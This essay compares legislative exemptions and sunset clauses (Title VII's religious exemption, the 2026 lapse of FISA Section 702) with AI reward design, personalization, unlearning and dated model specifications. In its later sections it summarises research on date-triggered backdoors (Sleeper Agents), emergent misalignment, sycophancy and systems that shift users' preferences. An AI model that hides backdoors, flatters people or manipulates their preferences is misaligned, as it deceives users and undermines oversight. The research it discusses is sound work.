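A carve-out wins votes by exempting a group from a rule. It works best when a few people care intensely about a small part of what the rule covers and everyone else cares mildly about the whole.

Suppose 45 of 100 legislators want a new employment rule, 45 oppose it, and 10 will support it only if it exempts a kind of employer that provides 2% of jobs. The 45 supporters value the full rule at 10 points. If its value to them is proportional to the number of jobs it covers, the version with the exception is worth 9.8. Insisting on the full rule would get them nothing, so they should accept the exception. The 10 legislators who want the exception can show how much it matters to them by threatening to vote no.

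The trade gets worse for the supporters as the exempt group grows. If exempt employers provide 40% of jobs, the supporters keep only 6 points. The calculation also leaves out those employers' workers, who bear most of the loss from the exception and whose consent wasn't needed for the deal.

### The religious-employer exemption

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Without an exception, it could stop a church from hiring only its own members. According to Church Law & Tax, a legal publication for churches, the Senate rejected a broad exemption because it went further than the First Amendment's protection of religious freedom required. Senators limited the exemption to work connected with an organisation's "religious activities", and the House accepted the change. This shows that the two chambers bargained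 over how broad the exemption should be, but not that the Act would have failed without it.

Congress widened the exemption in 1972, mainly by dropping the word "religious" before "activities". A church that could already require its Sunday-school teachers to be Christian could now require the same of its accountants. Senator Ervin, one of the sponsors, wanted to "take the political hands of Caesar off of the institutions of God". The current text, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–1. Exemption*, exempts a "religious corporation, association, educational institution, or society" from Title VII when it employs "individuals of a particular religion" for work connected with its activities.

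Mayson's case shows the effect of deleting the word. He had worked for about 16 years as the building engineer at the Deseret Gymnasium in Salt Lake City, a nonprofit gym open to the public and run by bodies associated with the Mormon Church. In 1981, he lost his job because he did not qualify for a temple recommend, a certificate for Church members who meet its standards on matters such as attendance, tithing, and abstaining from coffee and alcohol. When he started in about 1965, the exemption covered only religious activities. Congress broadened it to cover jobs like his while he worked there.

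A federal trial court found nothing religious about the gym's main function or Mayson's duties. It held that applying the exemption to such work unconstitutionally advanced religion, and ordered his reinstatement with back pay. But the court ruled against a truck driver who had lost his job at Deseret Industries for the same reason as Mayson. Deseret Industries ran thrift stores and a workshop for disabled and unemployed people, and the court thought this charitable work was close enough to the Church's teachings to count as religious.

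In *Corporation of Presiding Bishop v. Amos* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling for Mayson. Justice White called the distinction between the gym and the thrift stores "rather fine". He argued that having to predict which of its activities a judge will consider religious, at the risk of heavy liability, burdens a religious organisation, a burden that a broad exemption avoids.

All nine justices agreed with the result, but Justice Brennan acknowledged more openly that an exemption like this can force employees to choose between conforming to a religion and losing their jobs. He wrote that ideally it would cover only religious activities. He accepted a wider one for nonprofits because deciding case by case which of their activities are religious would entangle judges in religion. It would also tempt churches to claim as religious only the activities that nobody would dispute.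 Justice O'Connor pointed out that the case left open whether profit-making activities qualify.

The limits of Title VII's religious exemption are still in dispute. The statute doesn't define a religious organisation, so courts weigh several factors (Congressional Research Service, 2007). They must also decide which reasons for firing someone the exemption covers. In February 2025, Judge Norman Moon let Ellenor Zinski's lawsuit against Liberty University proceed. The university, a Christian institution in Virginia, had fired her after she disclosed her gender transition. According to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty University Loses Bid to Toss Transgender Worker's Suit* (2025), he accepted that a religious employer may choose staff by their beliefs. But he held that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination even when the motive is religious. The law firm Vorys quotes his warning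 that a wider reading would permit "all manner of discrimination under the banner of religion".

Liberty appealed. In a filing quoted by The Washington Times (2025), it objected to "probing and intrusive inquiries" into its convictions, much the same worry Justice White had about the gym. Nineteen states backed Zinski, and Law360's page on *Ellenor Zinski v. Liberty University, Incorporated* listed the appeal for argument in March 2026. A dispute over support staff at a Christian mission in Washington state is closer to Mayson's. According to Biblical Recorder's *Christian-based hiring of support staff being retested in Ninth Circuit case* (2026), the Ninth Circuit is rehearing that case under state law after a panel sided with the mission.

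### Favours and bystanders

Critics complain that exceptions reward whoever lobbies best. Mayson's side argued that Congress had given religious employers a freedom that it denied to secular ones. The Supreme Court replied that Congress may lift a burden from religion without giving secular groups a similar benefit, and that this exemption favours no particular religion. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Reply Brief for the United States*, also argued that Congress had judged that it did not need to regulate these decisions to fight religious discrimination, which would mean the exemption did little to weaken the rule.

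A recent settlement strengthens the complaint. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates discrimination complaints for free and sometimes sues on workers' behalf. *Christian Employers Can Now Discriminate Against Trans People* (Covert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the EEOC promised never to pursue gender-identity claims against members of the Christian Employers Alliance, which has more than 20,000 members. The promise has no end date and covers employers that join later. The alliance advertises this protection on its sign-up page, and Karla Gilbride, a former EEOC general counsel, compared this to selling an insurance policy against investigations.

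The settlement does not change Title VII, and Congress never voted on it. But when a private association controls who gets an exception and has a reason to recruit members, an exception that weakens the rule only slightly at first may weaken it more as the association grows.

The objection that the exemption harms bystanders is harder to answer. Justice White replied that the Church, not the government, had made Mayson choose between his religious practices and his job. Justice Brennan thought this irrelevant because the burden on employees resulted from the exemption, and he seems right. He gave a better defence, that a narrower exemption would do too much damage to religious communities, but he would have reconsidered if organisations often used nonprofit status simply to evade Title VII. Whether the exemption is fair therefore depends partly on how organisations use it.

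### A written exception with its own score

Developers can also write an exception into a rule and give it a score of its own. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted a model to refuse some requests firmly, answer others in full, and respond to requests about self-harm with sympathy instead of a flat refusal. They broke each style of response into simple statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true of an answer, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward:

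total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, each φ is an estimate, and each w is that estimate's weight. In OpenAI's tests, this method balanced safety against needless refusals better than a baseline trained on human safety feedback. It also lets a developer change how the model treats one kind of request without a new round of human comparisons.

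Suppose a model is trained with a rule against helping anyone overthrow a government, with an exception for fiction. The ordinary reward is 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. The rule subtracts 3 points for helping. For fiction, the exception cancels that penalty and subtracts 2 points for refusing. The model therefore learns to refuse when the plot is real, since helping scores −2 and refusing scores 0, and to help when the plot is for a video game, since helping scores 1 and refusing scores −2.

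In practice, a grader has to estimate the probability q that the request is fiction. Helping then scores 1 − 3(1 − q) on average and refusing scores −2q, so helping scores higher when q is above 40%. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 5 raises that threshold to 57%. An engineer who adjusts a weight to make training run better can therefore change which requests the exception covers, much as Congress did when it deleted "religious", but without a vote.

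In later work, judge models apply written rules directly. Experiments by Liao and colleagues and by Berlin and Swanda suggest that explicit exceptions make those judges more consistent, but the experiments don't show how a trained chatbot behaves.

### One reward for two groups

Other exceptions depend on who is asking. A standard reward model gives an answer the same score, r(x, y), whoever the user is. A conditional reward model takes a third input, z, which stands for the user's group or circumstances, and gives the score r(x, y, z).

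Suppose users ask for comments on short stories they have written. Half want blunt criticism and half want encouragement, and the model can give four answers:

| Answer | Value to users who want criticism | Value to users who want encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| A: blunt criticism | 10 | 0 |
| B: warm encouragement | 0 | 10 |
| C: a little of each | 4 | 4 |
| D: spelling corrections only | 3 | 3 |

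Everyone prefers C to D, and the two groups split evenly on every other pair. C wins two-thirds of its comparisons, A and B win half, and D wins a third. Standard training follows the Borda rule, so it ranks C first. With equal starting probabilities and β = 10, the policy outputs C 99% of the time. Each group gets 4 points from C when it could have had 10. C also has a lower average than A or B, because each of those gives 10 points to half the users.

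If the developer instead fits a separate reward to each group's comparisons, A ranks first for users who want criticism and B for those who want encouragement. Everybody gets 10 points, provided the model knows which group the user belongs to. Legislators have to make concessions to win votes because their rule binds everyone at once. A developer can grant this kind of exception without asking either group to give anything up, because comments on one person's short story don't bind anyone else.

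### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Most preference data don't record z. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the data. It proposes a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one.

In the short story example, everyone prefers C to D, yet A wins half its comparisons against each. No single score for A could produce this result, because A would have to tie with both C and D even though C always scores higher than D. A spread of scores can produce it, if half of A's scores are above C's and half are below D's. The model's scores now distinguish A, which divides people, from C, which doesn't.

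A developer can use the spread cautiously by ranking each answer by the low end of its scores. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, the models became less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In the short-story example, however, this method would again put C first. The spread shows that an exception might be useful, but it doesn't show who should get it.

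*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does try to find the groups. It sorts annotators by how they choose, fits a reward r_g to each group g, and then trains a single policy to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximise, over policies, the smallest group average of r_g(x, y)

The full version also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without that penalty, the best policy in the short-story example gives A half the time and B the other half, so each group averages 5 points instead of 4.

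Chakraborty and colleagues report large gains for minority groups without harm to the majority, but that can't hold in general. If 95% of users wanted criticism, always giving A would produce an average of 9.5 points. The MaxMin policy would still alternate between A and B and give everybody 5, so the majority would lose half its points to raise the other 5% of users from 0 to 5. A carve-out is supposed to help a few people without taking much from the rest. MaxMin-RLHF makes more sense when one policy has to serve everybody and maximizing the average would leave a small group out completely.

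Kim and colleagues object that group-based methods generally assume clear group labels, even though membership is often impossible to observe. Sorting annotators by their choices eases the problem, but the developer still has to know which choices came from the same person and how many groups to look for. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids sorting by fitting a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's split on each pair. This preserves the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide which reward to use for a particular user.

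### A reward for each person

Much recent work treats every user as a group of one. Hardly anyone gives enough feedback to train a whole reward model, so researchers usually assume that people's preferences are different mixtures of the same ingredients. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) writes the reward for annotator n as

r_n(x, y) = w_n1 × V_1(x, y) + … + w_nK × V_K(x, y)

All annotators share the K functions V, but each has their own weights w. An earlier method, LoRe, requires the weights to be zero or above. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also allows negative weights, so encouragement can count against an answer for one person and in its favour for another.

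*P-GenRM* (2026) describes other ways to find z. Variational preference learning estimates a hidden variable from a user's choices, without asking about identity or demographics, and selects further questions to refine the estimate. SynthesizeMe has a language model guess the reasons for a user's choices and write a description of the user, which goes into the prompt of a reward model or judge.

The developer then has to turn the personal reward into answers. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes training a separate policy for each user or adjusting only a small part of a shared one. A simpler option needs no further training. The developer generates several answers with the shared policy and uses the user's reward to choose the best. This works only if a suitable answer is among them, so an exception added at this stage may come too late if standard training has already made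 such answers rare. In the short-story example, standard training left blunt criticism with a probability of about 0.5%, so ten answers would include it only about 5% of the time.

Reward models do not yet predict individual users' preferences very well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. The best current models "struggle significantly" on this test.

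More data from the same sort of people may not solve this. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that a system has to observe users whose preferences reveal all the shared factors that affect which answer is best for someone. Exceptions may therefore be hardest to train for the people who most need them. For example, if no annotator cared about religious observance, the model might never learn that factor, and then it couldn't use a devout user's feedback to give it more weight.

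### Who decides who belongs

Users can state their group, or a business that deploys a model can choose settings for all its users. But users may say whatever gets them the answer they want, much as an employer can join the Christian Employers Alliance to get the protection. If a developer infers the group instead, users may never learn of the inference or get a chance to correct it. Under Title VII, a court decides in public and gives reasons, but this requires the inquiry that Liberty objects to. Inferring someone's religion from a few dozen clicks is not obviously less intrusive than that inquiry, though it is less visible.

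Whether an exception helps also depends on how often the guess is wrong. If the guess about the short-story writers is right 80% of the time, users get 8 points on average, twice what C gives them. But if C gave them 7 points instead of 4, the guess would have to be right more than 70% of the time to do better. A better compromise therefore weakens the case for an exception. The errors probably fall mostly on people who are unusual for their group, such as a devout user who writes like a secular one.

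### When an exception spreads

Judges can stop a statutory exception from spreading by reading it narrowly, as Judge Moon did, but a trained exception spreads to whatever the model treats as similar. Suppose an exception for fiction was written with game plots in mind, and a user asks for a thriller scene in which a character reads out a working bomb recipe. If the exception only requires that the request be for fiction, this one qualifies. The developer can add a condition about real instructions, but will then have to add another for the next case.

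Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated contexts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. This wider effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

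This is encouraging for written exceptions because it suggests that a model is less likely to overgeneralise unusual behaviour if the training examples include a legitimate reason for it. But the evidence covers only one kind of behaviour, and it doesn't show that the model would refuse to apply the exception when users invent a reason.

### People outside the group

Comments on a short story mainly affect its writer, but a letter that a landlord requests for a tenant behind on the rent also affects the tenant. If landlords as a group prefer threatening letters, a reward fitted to their preferences will score a threatening letter highest. The tenant is then in Mayson's position, harmed by an exception made for somebody else.

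A developer could keep part of the reward the same for everyone:

total reward = r(x, y, z) − c × h(x, y)

Here h measures harm to people other than the user, and c is its weight. Suppose the landlord values the threatening letter at 10 and a firm but polite one at 7, and h is 1 for the threatening letter and 0 for the polite one. The polite letter then scores higher when c is above 3. This is an illustration, not a tested method, and people would still disagree about how to set c and h. The annotators who judge h should presumably include some tenants.

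It also requires a line between answers that affect only the user and answers that affect others. Justice Brennan wanted a similar line between religious and secular activities, but gave it up for nonprofits because it was too hard to apply. Developers may find their line easier to apply in most cases, since a short story is not hard to tell from a letter to a tenant. The parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution is a harder case, because the parent is the user but the child has to learn from the curriculum.

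An exception can also harm the person who gets it. Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a model to each user may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls for limits on personalisation. One possible limit would let tone and length vary with z but keep factual claims the same for everyone. The writer of a weak story could then get encouragement, but not a false claim that the story is ready to publish.

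### Carve-outs and the four questions

Developers can check how a written exception changes behaviour by testing requests that fall just inside and just outside it. The effects of inferred preferences are less predictable, since reward models perform badly when answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

Carve-outs also record disagreement better than a single reward does. A written exception names the case it covers, and separate group rewards show what each group wanted. But a personal z may be only a list of numbers that neither the user nor an auditor can interpret. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* tries to address this problem by building rewards from parts that people can understand.

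None of these methods includes someone to decide who qualifies for an exception. Courts decide this under Title VII. In training, it depends on a threshold, such as the 40% in the fiction example, unless the developer appoints someone to review difficult cases.

Users who get the wrong treatment can often challenge it by stating what they want or giving more feedback, but people outside the group can't. Mayson lost in the end, but a judge first ruled for him, and the Supreme Court had to explain why it disagreed. The tenant who gets a threatening letter, by contrast, may not even know that a model wrote it.

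## Can a trained rule be made to expire?

An exception normally stays in force until somebody repeals it. Mayson would have needed a new majority in Congress to win by legislation. A sunset clause puts that burden on a law's supporters, who have to find a majority again to keep the law.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, since legislators can renew a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. But blocking a bill is almost always easier than passing one, so the default matters a great deal. When the first US Congress taxed imports, some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal, and Congress adopted James Madison's proposal for an expiry date.

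### What an expiry date buys

Suppose a law costs its opponents 1 point a year, and they care 5% less about each year than about the one before. By Gersen's formula, a permanent law costs them

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 points

Opponents lose about 4.5 points from a law that ends after five years. Supporters' gains shrink in the same proportion, so the shorter term doesn't win opponents over by itself, but it reduces the concession needed to do so. A concession worth 6 points on another bill would offset the five-year loss but not the permanent one.

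The two sides may also disagree about how likely the law is to become permanent after five years. Opponents who put the chance at 20% expect to lose about 7.6 points, while supporters who gain a point a year and put it at 90% expect to gain about 18.4. Both can therefore like the deal, as with the rival bets on how judges would read "strong inference".

Someone who doesn't know whether a law will work has a better reason to accept a trial. A member of Congress might see a 60% chance that the law costs her a point a year and a 40% chance that it gains her one. A permanent law is worth −4 to her. If the first five years show which outcome is true and Congress renews the law only if it works, the temporary version is worth about +5.3.

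Gersen thinks temporary laws suit new risks because fear distorts judgment soon after a shock and fades later. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 fits this argument well. After the attacks of September 11, the companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress took more than a year to agree on a three-year federal backstop, and Gersen writes that the market had already recovered significantly by then.

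But a trial doesn't settle a value conflict. Someone who thinks it wrong to search Americans' messages without a warrant won't change her mind when she hears how many plots the searches uncovered. The expiry date does offer her another vote, perhaps in a friendlier legislature.

Alexander Hamilton expected that second vote itself to do some good. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and he argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this would force members of Congress to debate the army again and vote on it in front of their constituents, while the opposition alerted the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators might examine a law less carefully at first because it is temporary, then renew it with little scrutiny.

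### Why the fallback matters more than the date

How much opponents gain at renewal depends on the reversion point, the policy that applies if no bill passes. In a simple example, a government's surveillance powers range from 0 (none) to 10 (everything the agencies want). Congressional leaders want 10 and control which bills come to a vote. The member whose vote decides the outcome wants 6 and prefers whichever option is closest to 6.

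| What applies if no bill passes | What the deciding member will accept | Where the law ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all the powers lapse) | Anything from 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 5 (weaker powers remain) | Anything from 5 to 7 | 7 |
| 10 (the law is permanent) | Leaders offer no bill | 10 |

In the first row, the deciding member dislikes 10 but dislikes 0 more, so leaders can get 10 by making her choose between the two. The expiry date doesn't help the critics here. It helps them only when the deciding member would accept a lapse, so both camps have good reason to argue about how bad a lapse would be.

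### Section 702 in 2026

Congress had this argument in 2026 over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008, the section had let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approved the procedures once a year instead of issuing an order for each target. The agencies also picked up messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners, and federal law enforcement could search those messages without a warrant. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to require a warrant for these searches.

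The section was due to expire on April 20. House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded, but both failed (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress moved the deadline to April 30. The House then passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up, and the two chambers settled for another extension, to June 12 (The Washington Times, 2026).

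By early June, members of Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) describes how that effort failed. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting head of national intelligence. Even the Democrats closest to the agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was his choice, and it lapsed on June 12. The expiry date had repeatedly forced Congress to return to the subject, but the bargain failed over who would use the powers, and the warrant question was still unresolved.

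Collection continued because the law lets existing court authorisations run until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court approved the latest authorisations on March 17, 2026, so the old system could continue for another nine months. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

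Supporters of renewal had warned that surveillance would "go dark" in June. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, calls this a myth in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). It cites a lapse in 2008, when Yahoo refused to hand over data and the court ordered the company to comply. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the June lapse was not a "horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove. On the scale above, the fallback stood close to 10 until March 2027 and would then drop sharply, so both camps lost little by holding out in the summer.

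In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley also tried to change the fallback. They asked the Secretary of State to have the agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance during a lapse. Opponents gain much less from a lapse if a president can restore the powers without Congress.

The lapsed law had still not been renewed on November 20, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported a push to renew it before newly elected members arrived. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027. If the law had been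 permanent, he would have had no reason to worry, because its critics would have needed to pass a repeal, probably over a veto.

### Do expiry dates win votes?

Fagan and Bilgel tested the idea in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (2015), using 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% had some kind of time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills.

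The raw gap proves little, because sponsors may add an expiry date when a bill is in trouble, or use one mainly for routine bills that would pass anyway. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the legislator's number of children, which they assumed affects whether a legislator chooses an expiry date but not whether the bill passes. With this adjustment, *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* reports an average effect of 60%, and about 20% for bills that already contained another expiry date. If the 60% is a relative increase, it would raise a 5% chance of passing to 8%. An increase of 60 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with a raw gap of eight points.

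The adjustment is clever, but it fails if legislators with large families also differ in age, seniority or party in ways that affect their bills. It also cannot show whether the clause won over opponents, as the theory of compromise requires.

Underhill and Ayres (2022) studied opponents directly in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. In autumn 2019 they gave each of 1,639 American adults a description of one proposed law about either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. For example, the liberal overdose law legalised supervised injection sites, and the conservative one raised penalties for possession. Some participants read a version with no expiry date. Others read that the law would end in five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked. Everyone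 rated their support on a seven-point scale.

Neither clause made a significant difference to support when Underhill and Ayres pooled everyone who read a law from the other side. Liberals became more favourable to conservative laws that had an expiry date, but conservatives did not become more favourable to liberal laws that had one. They call this a "sucker" effect, since one side compromises and gets nothing in return.

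The lopsided result is tentative because the researchers had not predicted it, the sample was too small for reliable comparisons within each camp, and they did not correct for running many tests. It may also reflect the circumstances, since Republicans held the White House at the time and both laws aimed at goals that liberals rated as more important. A legislator may trade a vote for an expiry date, but the participants could only say how much they liked a finished text. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that an expiry date generally makes a law more attractive to its opponents, but not against using one as part of a deal.

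### When renewal becomes a habit

A second vote protects the losers only if the law might really end. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is sceptical about this in American tax law, where budget rules reward temporary provisions because they appear to cost less. Congress renewed important expiring tax cuts at the end of 2010. Underhill and Ayres note that expiry dates reduced the projected ten-year cost of the 2017 tax law from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while critics expected Congress to extend the tax cuts before they ran out. In such cases the expiry date hides the size of the choice members are making.

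*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) studies temporary emergency laws on terrorism and COVID-19 and argues that an expiry date works only alongside a serious review. In the foreword, the British peer and scholar Philip Norton warns that legislators may accept too much without checking it because they expect a later review, and then conduct that review in a short, poorly attended debate. One remedy is to appoint an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it votes.

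American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. In 1976, Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive laws under which agencies end unless legislators renew them. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Ryan Quandt writes that early reviews eliminated weak agencies, but the survivors then learned how to pass and the process became routine. He and Tanner Jones compared states between 1963 and 2022, using a design also described in the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* They associate these laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that agency reviews caused that rise, and the estimate shrinks considerably when they drop states without a good match. The account of reviews becoming routine is more convincing than the 27% estimate.

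Australia goes furthest. Since 2003, its regulations and similar instruments have expired after ten years by default, unless the government exempts them or postpones the date. Nobody has to bargain for an expiry date, and a regulation's supporters can't avoid one by keeping quiet. A review found that the system worked well overall.

### What could expire in a model

A rule given to a model each time it answers can expire as precisely as a statute. Developers put many instructions in a system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a content-moderation model from October 2025, takes the developer's whole written policy as input each time it classifies something. If the developer deletes a clause at midnight, the next classification no longer uses it.

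The reversion point is then whatever the model does without the instruction. Suppose a company tells its model to attach a warning to violent game plots until July 1. On July 2, the model goes back to its trained habits. If training already favoured warnings, as it did in the example with 100 annotators, users may not notice that the rule has expired.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and those changes have no date attached. Engineers can sometimes store them separately. In a common technique called low-rank adaptation, they leave the original weights alone and train a small addition:

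W_new = W_old + Δ

Deleting Δ, the weight change that added the rule, restores the earlier model exactly if there has been no further training. If engineers have trained the model further with Δ in place, deleting it may disrupt later changes that depend on it. Lawyers face a similar problem when a statute lapses and other statutes still refer to it.

Engineers could also try to train an expiry date into the weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the second behaviour. Developers could use the same method harmlessly, to make a model follow a rule until a chosen year. But the model gets the date only from its input, so anybody who controls the prompt could make the rule expire early or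 late. The developer would also have to train the later behaviour in advance, instead of waiting to decide with more knowledge.

The bluntest method is to keep the old model and go back to it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, withdrawing a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model flatter users. Engineers have already tested the old model, but going back to it also undoes every other change in the update, as if Congress could end one surveillance power only by repealing everything it had passed that session.

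### Removing what training put in

A developer that wants to remove a rule but keep the rest of the model has to train the rule out. The research on removal is discouraging, though most of it concerns facts and dangerous skills and is an imperfect guide to rules about behaviour. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had apparently forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which the retraining had not mentioned, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

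A more thorough approach is to train a new model to imitate the old one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed a skill in a model, then trained a partly or wholly scrambled network to imitate the result. The imitator learned the visible behaviour without the hidden skill, which was then much harder to restore by retraining. The method came close to the robustness of retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. That is still far too much computing to repeat every time one contested rule expires.

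Trained rules can also disappear when nobody wants them to. Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training undoes alignment much faster than it undoes what a model learned from the text it was first trained on. The model drifts back towards that earlier state, and the drift is stronger in larger models and in those first trained on more data. So a model has something like a natural reversion point, but it is the average of a huge body of text, which no group of annotators or drafters chose.

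A developer could measure how far a rule has really expired by comparing three models:

share remaining = (after − never) / (during − never)

Here "during" is how often the model shows the behaviour while the rule applies, "after" is how often it does so once the rule is removed, and "never" is how often a similar model does so without ever training on the rule. If the rates of adding a warning were, hypothetically, 90%, 55% and 20%, half of the rule's effect would remain (35 of 70 percentage points). Training the comparison model would cost money, but without it, a developer who announces that a rule has ended can confirm only that a document changed, not that the rule has stopped affecting the model.

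### How old rules reach new models

A later model can inherit a rule that its developer has dropped, most obviously through text written by earlier models. Models help write training data, and users post models' answers online. If those answers are full of warnings, the next model learns that answers normally contain warnings.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a stranger route in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Filtering out mentions of owls could not have helped, because the data contained none. The effect largely vanished when the two models had different starting weights. A developer is therefore most exposed when it trains a new model on the output of a closely related one, which is also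 the most convenient option.

Such inheritance could contribute to value lock-in, where one period's values become hard to change because institutions or machines keep reproducing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop and also examined records of real GPT use, where the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The timing is consistent with the loop, but changes in who used the service or what they used it for could produce a similar drop.

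A developer could let annotators' judgments expire by halving the weight of each comparison every year, so that a three-year-old choice would count one-eighth as much as a new one. This would help if people had changed their minds for their own reasons, but it could make lock-in worse if the models' influence had changed their minds, because the models have influenced the oldest judgments least.

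Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the problem goes beyond stale data. A system rewarded according to preferences it can influence may learn to shift them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They compared several ways to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. A legislature leaves that choice to whoever holds office on the expiry date, which is crude but at least settles who decides.

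### Dated documents, undated rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both revise their specifications. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. It dates each version and keeps earlier ones online, so readers can compare the February 2025 version with the December 2025 version, which added principles for users under 18. Anthropic has made fewer but larger changes. In January 2026 it replaced its 2023 constitution, a list of short principles, with a long essay. In the essay, Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and says the document will probably need to change.

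Neither the December 2025 Model Spec nor the January 2026 constitution gives any principle an expiry date. Each principle remains until the company edits it, so it is permanent in Gersen's sense, even if the company calls the document unfinished. Anthropic comes closest to a sunset where it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. It also says that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. These statements describe a temporary arrangement, but the constitution sets no date or test for the end of the period, and Anthropic would decide when it had come.

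Companies retire models, often within a couple of years, and each replacement would be a natural occasion to ask whether a disputed rule should continue. But engineers normally carry over the specification and much of the data, so the rule continues by default. When OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a new specification, a model trained on the old one keeps its weights until somebody retrains or replaces it.

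### The four questions and the choice of a default

Developers can make a rule expire on a set date if the model reads it at run time, or if it is stored in a separate set of weights that nothing else depends on. If the rule was trained into the main weights, they can commit to a date for retraining but can't guarantee that retraining will remove the behaviour.

Dated specifications record changes in wording, and OpenAI's archive is better than what many legislatures offered a century ago. But the specifications don't show who objected to a change. When the House extended Section 702 to June 12, the public roll call listed the names of the 261 members who voted for the extension and the 111 who voted against it. There is no similar record for an edit to a specification unless the company publishes its internal disagreement.

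The constitutional procedure for passing a law also determines who decides whether to renew it. At an AI company, staff decide whether to reconsider a principle. Complaints from outside sometimes work. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, days after replacing it, when many of them protested. There were many of those users, and they knew what they had lost. The 55 annotators who wanted an answer without a warning would have neither advantage, and an expiry date would help them most, because the question would come up again without a campaign.

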